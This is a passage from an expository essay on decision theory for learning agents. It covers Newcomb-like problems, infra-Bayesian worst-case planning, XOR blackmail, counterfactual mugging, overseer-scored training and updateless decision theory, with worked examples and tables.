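Forced exploration also solves the basic problem, but an agent that makes many decisions may face one in which a single random act is disastrous. Exploring at random also doesn't show how well an act works as a habit, as with the self-driving car. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a woman applying to be a security guard might profit from one random theft, but an interviewer who can read her character would not hire a habitual thief.

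Garrabrant shows that an exploring agent with a logical inductor also learns to two-box if the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Such a predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so it predicts only the agent's policy, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The auction might not avoid this problem, because its guarantee for one-boxing requires the box to be full whenever the agent one-boxes, and a predictor with less computing power than the agent might misjudge some rounds.

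Demski's essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* shows how two theories can fit the same experience. A perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and the transparent box holds $1. On the causal theory, two-boxing always pays $1 more than one-boxing would have paid in the same round. On the rival theory, one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. An agent who is certain she will two-box expects $1 from it on both theories, and she gets $1. The theories differ only in what she would get from one-boxing, which is $0 on the causal theory and $10 on the rival theory.

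If she is unsure what she will do, the theories disagree about both acts. At even odds, the causal theory values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. The rival theory will turn out right about whichever act she takes, so its supporters should make money. Demski thinks they may not if people can bet on what the untaken act would have paid. After she one-boxes and gets $10, believers in the causal theory will price two-boxing at $11, and nothing that happens later can prove them wrong. If bets on untaken acts are void, the rival theory's supporters can profit from being right. In Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, only the winner pays and collects, so no money depends on the untaken act.

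An agent with a richer model of itself still faces this difficulty. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents that predict their own acts along with everything else, and so treat their choices as evidence about similar agents. They prove that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, if the true world is among those they consider. Even when those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens, they can be wrong about what would follow from acts that nobody takes.

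Such a model can fail even for acts that the agent does take. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider an idealized agent that predicts its acts and rewards together, in a world where each act is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the act. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will equal the act. An adversary would have to pick the acts, and it is unknown whether the agent's own choices could ever form such a sequence. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always sum to one removes the problem in this and every other deterministic world.

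### Choosing as if one did not yet know

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns knowledge that an agent would do better to ignore. Suppose the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while a powerful predictor considers both equally likely. The agent chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large prize, say $100, provided the predictor expects it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0.

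An agent that always takes the ten earns $10. An agent that takes the ten when the bit is 1 and the five when it is 0 earns $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. But once the agent knows the bit, it has no reason to follow this better policy. If the bit is 0, there is no prize to win and the ten pays more. If the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. So it learns to take the ten every time.

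Demski and Garrabrant give a more natural example. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it, because she then loses nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. She would not learn from the auction to keep a low card hidden, because the hypothesis "show a low card, and lose nothing" never breaks its promise.

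A Bayesian agent can solve such problems by choosing the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned anything. This is called updateless decision theory. It works only if the prior already covered every situation that might arise. An agent with limited computing power keeps thinking of new possibilities and working out new facts, and its earlier beliefs may have been too crude for choosing a good policy. Garrabrant knew of no way to give a logical inductor earlier beliefs that would be suitable for this.

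### What is built in and what is learned

Bounded inductive rationality is a middle position between learning how to decide and having a rule built in. The designer specifies the standard and the set of hypotheses, and the agent learns which advice to follow. The designer doesn't have to tell it that one-boxing pays or give it a theory of counterfactuals. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with Stuart Russell's approach, in which the designer looks for the best program that a given machine can run, and so has to solve the hard decision problem. Their agents are much easier to design, but may behave badly for a long time before they learn.

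The standard is not neutral between decision theories, though. In the auction example, a causal theorist claims that two-boxing pays 0.2 more than one-boxing would have paid in the same round, not that it will pay 1. No hypothesis can promise that difference, because a promise concerns only the reward the agent will actually receive. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave the rewards of untaken acts undefined, and they say that in simple Newcomb-like cases their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. I therefore think the standard already contains much of the answer to Newcomb's problem, and what the agent learns is how much each choice pays.

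The designer also has to decide what counts as a single decision, and the standard offers little help with plans that take several steps. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers an auction in which bidders buy the right to a later reward. Suppose an act leads to a coin toss that pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the reward. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a rival can wait for the toss and, if it lands heads, buy the reward for just over 10. The first bidder then gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, and can no longer afford to bid 10. An alternative worth only 8 would win the auction. But if owners never have to sell, a bidder who starts out rich can buy up rewards far in advance and keep better plans out.

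## Learning a model of the world and choosing by it

In the auction, a hypothesis can be just a piece of advice and a promised reward. An agent can instead learn a model of how its observations depend on its acts, and use the model to predict the result of each act. Most writing on decision theory covers only how to use the model. The philosopher gives the agent a finished model, such as "the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time", and asks what the agent should do.

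Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in 2019 that nobody can study how an agent chooses by a model without studying how it learns the model. She was replying to Lukas Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, which had pointed out that no formal theory yet gave the right answers to all the standard puzzles. Kosoy thought the puzzles left out the learning step, and that a kind of model is meaningful only if it comes with a way to learn models of that kind.

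Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against a predictor who foresees her choices. She looks in the opaque box after choosing, and finds money in it whenever she took only that box and never when she took both. In the model she learns, taking one box therefore causes the money to appear. This is wrong, because the predictor filled the box before she chose, but nothing she sees in the game contradicts it. If she follows CDT and picks the act with the best effects according to her model, she takes one box. CDT's recommendation thus depends on how she formed her beliefs about causes.

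Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner would end up one-boxing in repeated play is too strong. Learners that value single acts can settle on two-boxing when the predictor predicts only their policy. Later in the exchange, she called this version of the problem harder because an agent can hardly learn from experience that the predictor is responding to a probability.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, objected that people can use a simplification without believing it. Someone can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible. In the same way, a philosopher can set learning aside to study choice. The objection has some force, because two people who agree on every fact about the predictor can still disagree about what to do. But Kosoy's argument lets us ask of each puzzle whether the agent could have learned from experience that she was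 in it.

### Blackmail by letter

Kosoy's next example was XOR blackmail. Suppose a homeowner has a 10 per cent chance of getting termites each year, and an infestation costs her $10,000 (the figures are invented). A blackmailer knows whether she has termites and can foresee whether she would pay. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if either she has termites or she would pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The letter explains all of this.

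If she gets the letter and pays, she has no termites. If she gets it and refuses, she has them. Under EDT she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $10,000, and pays. Under CDT she refuses, because the termites are either there or not and her payment has no effect on them. FDT also recommends refusing. Over 1,000 years, the two policies would lead to roughly these results:

| | Always pays | Always refuses |
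|---|---|---|
| Years with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 900 | 100 |
| Total paid to the blackmailer | $900,000 | $0 |
| Total damage | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss per year | $1,900 | $1,000 |

Paying does nothing about the termites and brings the homeowner more letters. But if she keeps an average of her losses for each act in each situation, she will learn to pay, because in years when the letter came, she lost $1,000 if she paid and $10,000 if she refused.

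Kosoy's solution was to let the agent learn incomplete models and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. One incomplete model is that termites come in 10 per cent of years, whatever the homeowner does. It gives no probabilities for the letter. Another is that termites never come in a year when she pays the blackmailer. This model gives no probabilities for years without a letter. Both fit everything she could observe. The worst average losses they allow are:

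| Policy | "Termites in 10 per cent of years" | "No termites if I pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Always refuse | $1,000 | $10,000 |

For someone who always pays, the worst case under the first model is that the letter comes every year. Under the second model, the worst case is that the letter never comes and the termites always do. She can therefore limit her losses to $1,000 a year under the first model, but only to $10,000 under the second. According to Kosoy, an agent that can learn the first model will eventually lose no more than $1,000 a year on average, which requires it to refuse.

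The first model must describe the rate of termites over all years. A model in which the chance of termites is still 10 per cent after a letter arrives would be false, because a homeowner who always refuses finds termites every time she gets a letter.

A homeowner who has always paid could also add detail to the second model. In her experience, the letter comes in 90 per cent of years and termites come in the rest. With these details, paying guarantees an average loss of $1,900 a year. She might believe that refusing would bring termites every year, and nothing in her record would contradict this. But if she is patient enough, it is worth refusing for a while to find out, since she could save $900 a year from then on.

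### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed this approach into a theory they named infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explained the basic idea in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A Bayesian's hypothesis is a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian's is a set of them. For a single event, the set might contain every probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The set must be convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.

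The agent still gives each hypothesis a starting probability. The value of a policy is then

value = sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis) × (lowest expected reward under any distribution in its set)

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. Decision theorists call this a maximin rule, because it maximizes a minimum.

In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless string of bits. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complicated for any computer to calculate. A Bayesian can only work with hypotheses she can calculate, and each of them gives definite probabilities for all the bits. She is therefore wrongly certain that the whole world is simple enough to calculate. An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. She can learn this pattern and benefit from it without having an opinion on the other bits.

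She needs this freedom when something can predict her. If a predictor can work out everything she will do, she can't also work out everything it will do, because she could then do the opposite of what it predicted. A complete description of the predictor is therefore too complicated to be one of her hypotheses.

Replacing each set with the average of its distributions would make the agent a Bayesian again, because the average is a single distribution. Kosoy explained in a later episode, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that a Bayesian has guarantees only in environments that match something in its prior.

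*Belief functions and decision theory*, a post from the series that introduced the theory, explains that if the real world has one of the properties on an infra-Bayesian agent's list, then in the long run the agent will do at least as well as someone who knew about that property could guarantee. This holds for very patient agents, and only if some policy could learn every hypothesis on the list without falling into a trap, meaning a mistake that loses a lasting share of the reward. The list therefore doesn't have to contain a full description of the world (realizability), but it does have to contain a true property that is useful. Knowing that every second bit is 0 will not help if all the rewards depend on the other bits.

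An agent that plans for the worst case can also look stubborn. Aryal and colleagues describe two slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The exact probabilities may change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The guaranteed averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, even if the first has paid more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could make the first machine attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. If there is no such opponent and the first machine keeps paying more often, the agent earns less than it would by switching.

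### A coin that landed the other way

Kosoy admitted in 2019 that incomplete models did not solve counterfactual mugging. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who would pay can expect an average of

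½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950

and one who would refuse gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, the million is no longer available and paying only loses her $100. Both CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing.

Suppose she plays 1,000 rounds and always refuses. In about 500 rounds the predictor asks her for money, and in the others nothing happens. She would see the same thing if the predictor never gave money to anyone. If she always pays, she gets a million every time the coin lands tails, but she would also get it if the predictor gave a million to everybody. When the coin lands tails, she never finds out what the predictor expected her to do on heads.

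If she switched from refusing to paying, she would start getting money on tails, and a learner that compares whole policies would notice. But in the models Kosoy had in mind, an observation can depend only on what has happened so far. The true rule depends on what the agent would have done in the same round if the coin had landed the other way, so it was not among those models.

Kosoy suggested letting the agent commit before the toss. It might, for example, bind itself to pay on heads for the next ten rounds. The commitment is an actual event, so a model can link it to later rewards. After a few tries, the agent would find that it gets $1,000,000 on tails when it is committed and nothing otherwise. Over ten committed rounds, it would receive about $5,000,000 and pay about $500.

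### Demski's objections

Abram Demski agreed that learning and choice belong together, but doubted that commitments were a satisfactory solution. An agent that can bind itself might do so before it knows much about the world, and then be stuck with a foolish commitment forever. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after a finite time. An agent could still do itself permanent harm in a world with traps, but she regarded that as a separate problem.

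Demski accepted that expiring commitments would usually work, except in games where each player gains by committing first, since the players might all rush to commit too early. He also disliked the arbitrary time limit. Kosoy thought the agent might choose the limit itself as it went along. She was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging. An agent that expected to face such problems could build a successor that could make commitments.

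They disagreed more about weak predictors. Demski asked what would happen in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor learned from the agent's choices but thought much more slowly than the agent. He worried that the agent might settle on two-boxing or keep switching. If it usually took both boxes, it would find a model in which one-boxing fills the box attractive. But if it usually took only one, a model in which the box stays full whatever it does would also look attractive.

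Kosoy replied that the agent could completely model a predictor this simple. The agent would learn that if it one-boxed for long enough, the predictor would start to fill the box. If the predictor only analyzed the agent's program and ignored its choices, the agent would learn to two-box. She didn't think this was necessarily a failure, because a weak enough predictor no longer counts as a predictor. She had once joked about a program that always defects, with a note attached explaining that it defects only because it knows its opponent will.

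Demski then supposed that the agent cares much more about the present than the future. Let the opaque box hold 10 when full and the transparent box 5, and let the predictor forecast that the agent will repeat its last choice. By taking both boxes, the agent gains 5 now but loses 10 in the next round. If it values reward in the next round less than half as much as reward now, it will take both boxes every time and earn 5 a round instead of 10.

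Kosoy thought such an agent should take both boxes, since it prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. Demski didn't think the agent's preferences justified this. If the predictor could study the agent before the first round and predict that round correctly, an agent disposed to one-box would earn 10 immediately. The impatient agent would earn 5, and impatience can't justify earning less right away. Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable in the first round. It might learn this by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it would also learn that one-boxing gets the box filled.

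Demski's remaining objection was that an agent that expects no more Newcomb-like problems has no future rewards to protect, so it will take both boxes. Even a slow predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agent also has no reason to one-box in the round before it, and so on back towards the start. Kosoy replied only indirectly, saying that the agents that interested her start out ignorant and have to learn, so they need to care about a long future.

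Demski and Kosoy came closest to agreeing on a suggestion of Demski's. An agent that thinks for a while before acting could decide early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy described how an agent might learn to do this. In each round the predictor tries to simulate the agent, and succeeds if the agent runs no programs that need too much computation for the predictor to reproduce. The agent can then learn an incomplete model in which the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. Since no other behavior guarantees as good an outcome, the agent comes to cooperate and keeps its thinking simple enough for the predictor to follow. But it still needs many rounds to learn this, so Demski's objection about the last round remains.

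### Ruling out false predictions

By 2021 Kosoy thought that infra-Bayesianism could handle counterfactual mugging without commitments. The new idea was to let the agent's hypothesis leave the predictor free to forecast anything, but to add that if a forecast ever turns out to be false, the agent gets an infinite reward. The agent will never see this happen with a reliable predictor, so the hypothesis fits all its experience. In Newcomb's problem, the rewards become:

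| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | infinite |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 |

An agent that plans for the worst case can ignore the infinite rewards, because they are never the worst case. One-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one box. AXRP also includes Kosoy's later, less artificial version, in which a false forecast is impossible. The set of distributions following a false forecast is therefore empty, and mathematicians treat the minimum of an empty set as infinite.

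In counterfactual mugging the same hypothesis makes the agent pay, provided that it also updates its beliefs in the right way. A Bayesian who sees heads discards the branch in which the coin landed tails. She then compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. An infra-Bayesian keeps the expected reward from the discarded branch and adds it to her calculation:

paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,950

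refusing: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

She therefore still agrees with the policy that looked best before the toss. Kosoy said that in repeated play, such an agent will come to earn as much as an updateless agent, as long as its prior includes the right hypothesis.

*Belief functions and decision theory* calls its own analysis of these puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and leaves open whether the agent could learn the problem from a broad prior. Experience cannot show the agent that a false forecast is impossible, or that one would bring an infinite reward. If the predictor never errs, the same observations also fit the original Newcomb's problem, in which a false forecast could leave a two-boxer with $1,001,000. So the designer has to supply this part of the model.

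The method also fails in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem that Topper simulated. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing them full, it leaves the large one empty, and she never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Her worst case is then $1,000 even if she would have taken only the large box on seeing both full, so she has no reason to adopt that policy.

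Adding a little randomness solves this problem. Suppose the box is full 1 per cent of the time regardless of the forecast. A false forecast then has some chance of being exposed, which would bring an infinite reward. Even a 1 per cent chance of that reward has infinite expected value, so the worst case is always a correct forecast. An agent who would take only the full box then gets $1,000,000, while one who would take both gets an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent can create the same effect by sometimes acting at random. Kosoy found that remedy a little hacky, though learners often need to explore anyway.

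### An agent that already knew the problem

The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem, which one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, was what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The threshold follows from the payoffs. One-boxing pays 10 if the predictor forecast it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 11 or 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is a, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The average reward works out as

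11 − 10a + p(20a − 11)

The agent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy a is above 0.55, and falls with p when a is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, always one-boxing earns an average of 9 and always two-boxing earns an average of 2.

Since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, it learned nothing about Newcomb's problem. An agent that compared policies by their ordinary expected reward would have chosen the same ones, so planning for the worst case made no difference. The experiment therefore doesn't test Kosoy's claim that an agent could learn to make the right choice.

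Another of their experiments did involve learning. The agent chose between two slot machines without knowing which was better. One paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paid 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was better, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned probabilities to both and always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

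| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% risky | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The Bayesian agent that wrongly expected a safe world did very badly because it kept choosing the machine that paid more often, which was the one with the trap. A Bayesian agent that explored more did only slightly better, with a median regret of 595.2. But with an accurate prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

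In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse machine in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so choosing it 99 times would add 39.6. The infra-Bayesian agent had to work out which machine paid more often, and then avoided it in case it was a trap.

So the worst-case rule protects against a bad prior but gives up some performance. It is worth using if the designer has no idea how dangerous the world is and a catastrophe would be very harmful. A designer with good evidence about the danger can build that evidence into an ordinary prior and avoid the loss in performance.

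### Agents that predict themselves

In 2019 Kosoy said that cooperation between similar agents was the one class of problems she was really unsure how to handle. Demski thought that agents running the same algorithm should be able to reach an outcome that they could not both improve on. Kosoy doubted at first that this was a reasonable requirement but moved towards his view during the exchange. She had become fairly confident that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of a certain kind when very patient players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and each reacts only to the other's last move.

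Meulemans and colleagues study cooperation using agents that predict their own actions and so treat those actions as evidence about similar agents. They argue that the law of effect works badly when other agents are also learning, because an agent's record describes how the others used to behave. The agent needs to predict what they will do next, and they may be trying to predict what it will do.

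A simplified example shows how an agent could learn that another is similar to her. Suppose a player gets 0.7 if both players cooperate and 0.4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0.1. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her opponent is a copy of her who always makes the same choice, and a 90 per cent chance that he tosses a coin. If w is her probability that he is a copy, the expected rewards for the current round are:

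cooperating: 0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.3w

defecting: 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.3w

Cooperating is better when w, her probability that he is a copy, is above 0.5. She starts with odds of 1:9 that he is a copy, so she defects. A copy always matches her choice and a coin-tosser matches it half the time, so each matching round doubles the odds that he is a copy. After four matching rounds, the odds are 16:9 and w is 0.64. She now cooperates, and if he is a copy, he does too. An agent that left its own acts out of its model would have noticed only that he defected four times in a row, and would have kept defecting.

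But an opponent who always defects would have produced the same four rounds. If she thinks he is as likely to be that kind of opponent as a copy, cooperating can at best do as well as defecting, and she must cooperate at least once to find out which he is. Meulemans and colleagues give their idealized agent a prior that favors worlds with short descriptions. They prove that with this prior, the agent's own policy gives it evidence about the rest of the world, because one description can cover several similar agents. This supports the copy hypothesis, although a program that always defects also has a very short description.

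Meulemans and colleagues try to make realizability hold, whereas Kosoy gave up this assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Making it hold is hard when two agents model each other, because each agent's list of hypotheses has to include the other's policy. Adding a missing policy to one agent's list changes what that agent believes, which may change its own best policy to one that is missing from the other agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one way of predicting avoids this loop. An agent that uses it can reason consistently about worlds containing other agents that use it, and its hypotheses still include every world that a computer could simulate.

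Meulemans and colleagues' agents choose as EDT recommends. Given the homeowner's records, they would presumably pay the blackmailer, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites. They would lose an average of $1,900 a year, compared with $1,000 for Kosoy's agent, even if both had learned all there was to learn about the letters and the termites. Kosoy was right that how an agent learns affects what kind of model it can have, but the designer still has to decide how the agent will use the model. Both the worst-case rule and EDT are built in before the agent learns anything.

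## Specifying the rule in advance

A designer who has to build in part of the decision rule could specify all of it. This is attractive when a choice comes only once, when nobody could undo a mistake, or when the agent will never see the results. But the rule has to determine a choice in every situation the agent might face, and a formula for expected utility is not enough to do that.

### Choices without feedback

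A captain deciding whether to abandon ship cannot try both options a hundred times and compare the average results. She can learn from other wrecks, but she needs some way to judge which ones resemble her situation, and she may never make another voyage on which to correct a bad judgment.

Good test results may not help much either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It passed the test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable systems to meet situations that their programmers never experienced or imagined, so they want to know why a decision procedure works, not just whether it has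 worked so far. Theorists can't imagine every situation either, but they can check the reasons behind a written rule, whereas a record of rewards gives them no reasons to check.

An agent that learns from reward also has to observe that reward. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, raised this problem with Demski, who wanted to replace the usual static decision theory with one based on learning. In the standard setup of learning theory, the learner sees its reward or loss immediately, but people also care about things they will never observe. Suppose a woman is leaving her savings to one of two charities and wants to save as many lives as possible. She will die before either charity spends the money, so she will never see how many lives her choice saves. She could choose the charity that makes her feel better, but then she would be using her feelings as the reward instead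 of the number of lives saved.

Kosoy replied that an agent's beliefs only have to be of a kind it could learn, and that some particular beliefs may come from its prior even if no experience could teach them. This answer works for the woman's beliefs about the charities, since she can read about what earlier donations achieved. But she also needs a way to turn those beliefs into a choice, and she will never get a reward from which she could learn to do that well. So someone has to give her a goal that refers to lives and a rule for pursuing it.

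### When the overseer's theory decides

An overseer could supply the missing reward by estimating how much good each choice will do. How she makes these estimates may then determine what the agent does. Oesterheld worked out when this happens for an agent that cares only about its reward, assuming that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

If the overseer in Newcomb's problem counts the winnings before she gives a score, the score is just the amount of money, whatever decision theory she believes in. When the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent that follows EDT expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. An agent that follows CDT expects $1,000 more from two-boxing, so it two-boxes.

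Now suppose the money goes straight into a hidden investment, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to estimate the winnings. If she uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. If she uses CDT, she scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, however likely she thinks it is that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice causes its score in the ordinary sense, so EDT agents and CDT agents both make whichever choice she scores higher.

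| Overseer sees | Agent follows | Overseer uses EDT | Overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winnings | EDT | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| The winnings | CDT | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Only the choice | EDT | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Only the choice | CDT | One-boxes | Two-boxes |

Once the agent has one-boxed, an overseer who believes in CDT also expects it to have won about $900,000. If she reports that honestly, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of the winnings. Oesterheld thinks she might prefer to do that, since her main aim is presumably to get the agent to choose correctly.

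A designer who wants the overseer's judgment to prevail should have the overseer score each choice before learning how it turned out, although less accurate scores may slow down learning. If the overseer sees the choice and part of the result, the designer has to make sure that the overseer's decision theory and the agent's are both right. Oesterheld considers only single choices by an agent that already has a model of the world, so his result doesn't show what an agent would learn over time. But it does show that leaving the rule to training isn't neutral, because the designer may already have decided whether the agent takes one box or two by choosing what the overseer sees and how she calculates the score.

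### Evaluating acts the agent will not take

One rule is simple to state: the agent lists its options, works out the expected utility of each and takes the best. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the hard part is working out what would happen if the agent took each option. A deterministic program will take exactly one act in a given situation, so for every other act, the designer has to describe a world in which the program does something it does not actually do.

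*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents EDT, CDT and FDT as different operations on a graph of causes and effects. EDT needs the least information of the three, because a designer can build its model just by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they observed, what they did and how well they did. These are the same averages as in the notebook, and they give no guidance about an act that no similar agent ever takes.

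For CDT, the designer needs to know what causes what. She draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and identifies the point, or node, that represents the agent's act. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to the act and works out the effects. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. No arrow leads from the agent's act to the copy's act, so the agent calculates that defecting gains it 1 more whatever the copy does, and both of them defect.

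The designer also has to identify which physical events make up the agent's act. A vast number of transistors produce a robot's decision, and a graph that represents the decision as a single node leaves them out. This omission can matter if some decisions take more computation than others and might overheat the processor. Soares and Fallenstein think graphs could probably represent such cases, but do not know how.

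### Can the agent repair its own rule?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a clever agent that starts with CDT would fix only some of the flaws in its rule, so designers could not leave all the fixes to the agent. Suppose a CDT agent knows that somebody is about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1, so it gives up CDT. But if it can rewrite itself only after the copying, its changes will not affect the copy, so it defects.

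An agent that starts with CDT would therefore prepare itself for Newcomb-like problems that begin in the future but not for those that have already begun. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how costly this could be. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would always refuse.

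If the agent would change itself to refuse payment, the blackmailer can work that out from its original code and will not send the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what she reads in that code, and that if the virus is coming anyway, paying will cost $50 million less than refusing. It therefore leaves itself open to blackmail. If it were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar problem, so an agent's starting rule can limit which better rules it will ever adopt.

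### Choosing an output

To avoid these failures, Soares and Fallenstein turn to updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The agent chooses a whole policy in advance, as if setting the output of its algorithm. Written as a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Draw a graph of the world in which one node stands for the output of the agent's decision algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on that output.
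2. List the available policies.
3. Set the node to each policy in turn and work out what changes.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each result.
5. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility and do what it prescribes for the present observation.

In the blackmail case, if the agent sets the node to "pay", the researcher's forecast changes with it and the agent loses $100 million. If the agent sets the node to "refuse", the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing, so it refuses. Against its copy, the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

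Nearly all the difficulty is in drawing the graph. It is easy to see that two machines with the same file will give the same output, but this is much harder to see if somebody has rewritten one of the programs in another language or deliberately scrambled it. The graph also needs separate arrows for a partial match. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph shows this correctly, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

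Suppose the opponent has never seen the agent's program but reasons in a similar way because both learned from the same books. How much would the opponent's choice change if the agent's algorithm had a different output? A designer can sometimes test a causal link by changing the cause and watching what happens, but she can't answer this question that way, because changing the program would make it a different algorithm. Neither Soares and Fallenstein nor the later paper on FDT gives a general method for answering such questions.

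Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version that does not need the graph. It treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one searches for a proof that some policy would lead to it. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the blackmail case, the agent can prove that refusing leads to no loss, even though nobody has told it where its copies are.

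This search also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. If the proof system proved that the agent will not take the five, it would also prove "if I take the five, I get $10." The agent would then take the five, making the first conclusion false. A reliable proof system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent takes the ten. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result.

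But the protection works only when the search is about the agent's own program. For example, a trivial program might always output "low", which pays 1, when "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. One can easily prove that the program does not output "medium", and therefore also that if it does output "medium", it gets 3. The search may then pick "medium" as the best policy. The method also needs outcomes that follow with certainty, and it assumes that the agent can determine whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general.

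Being good at prediction can also hurt such an agent. Suppose the agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### Schwarz's objections

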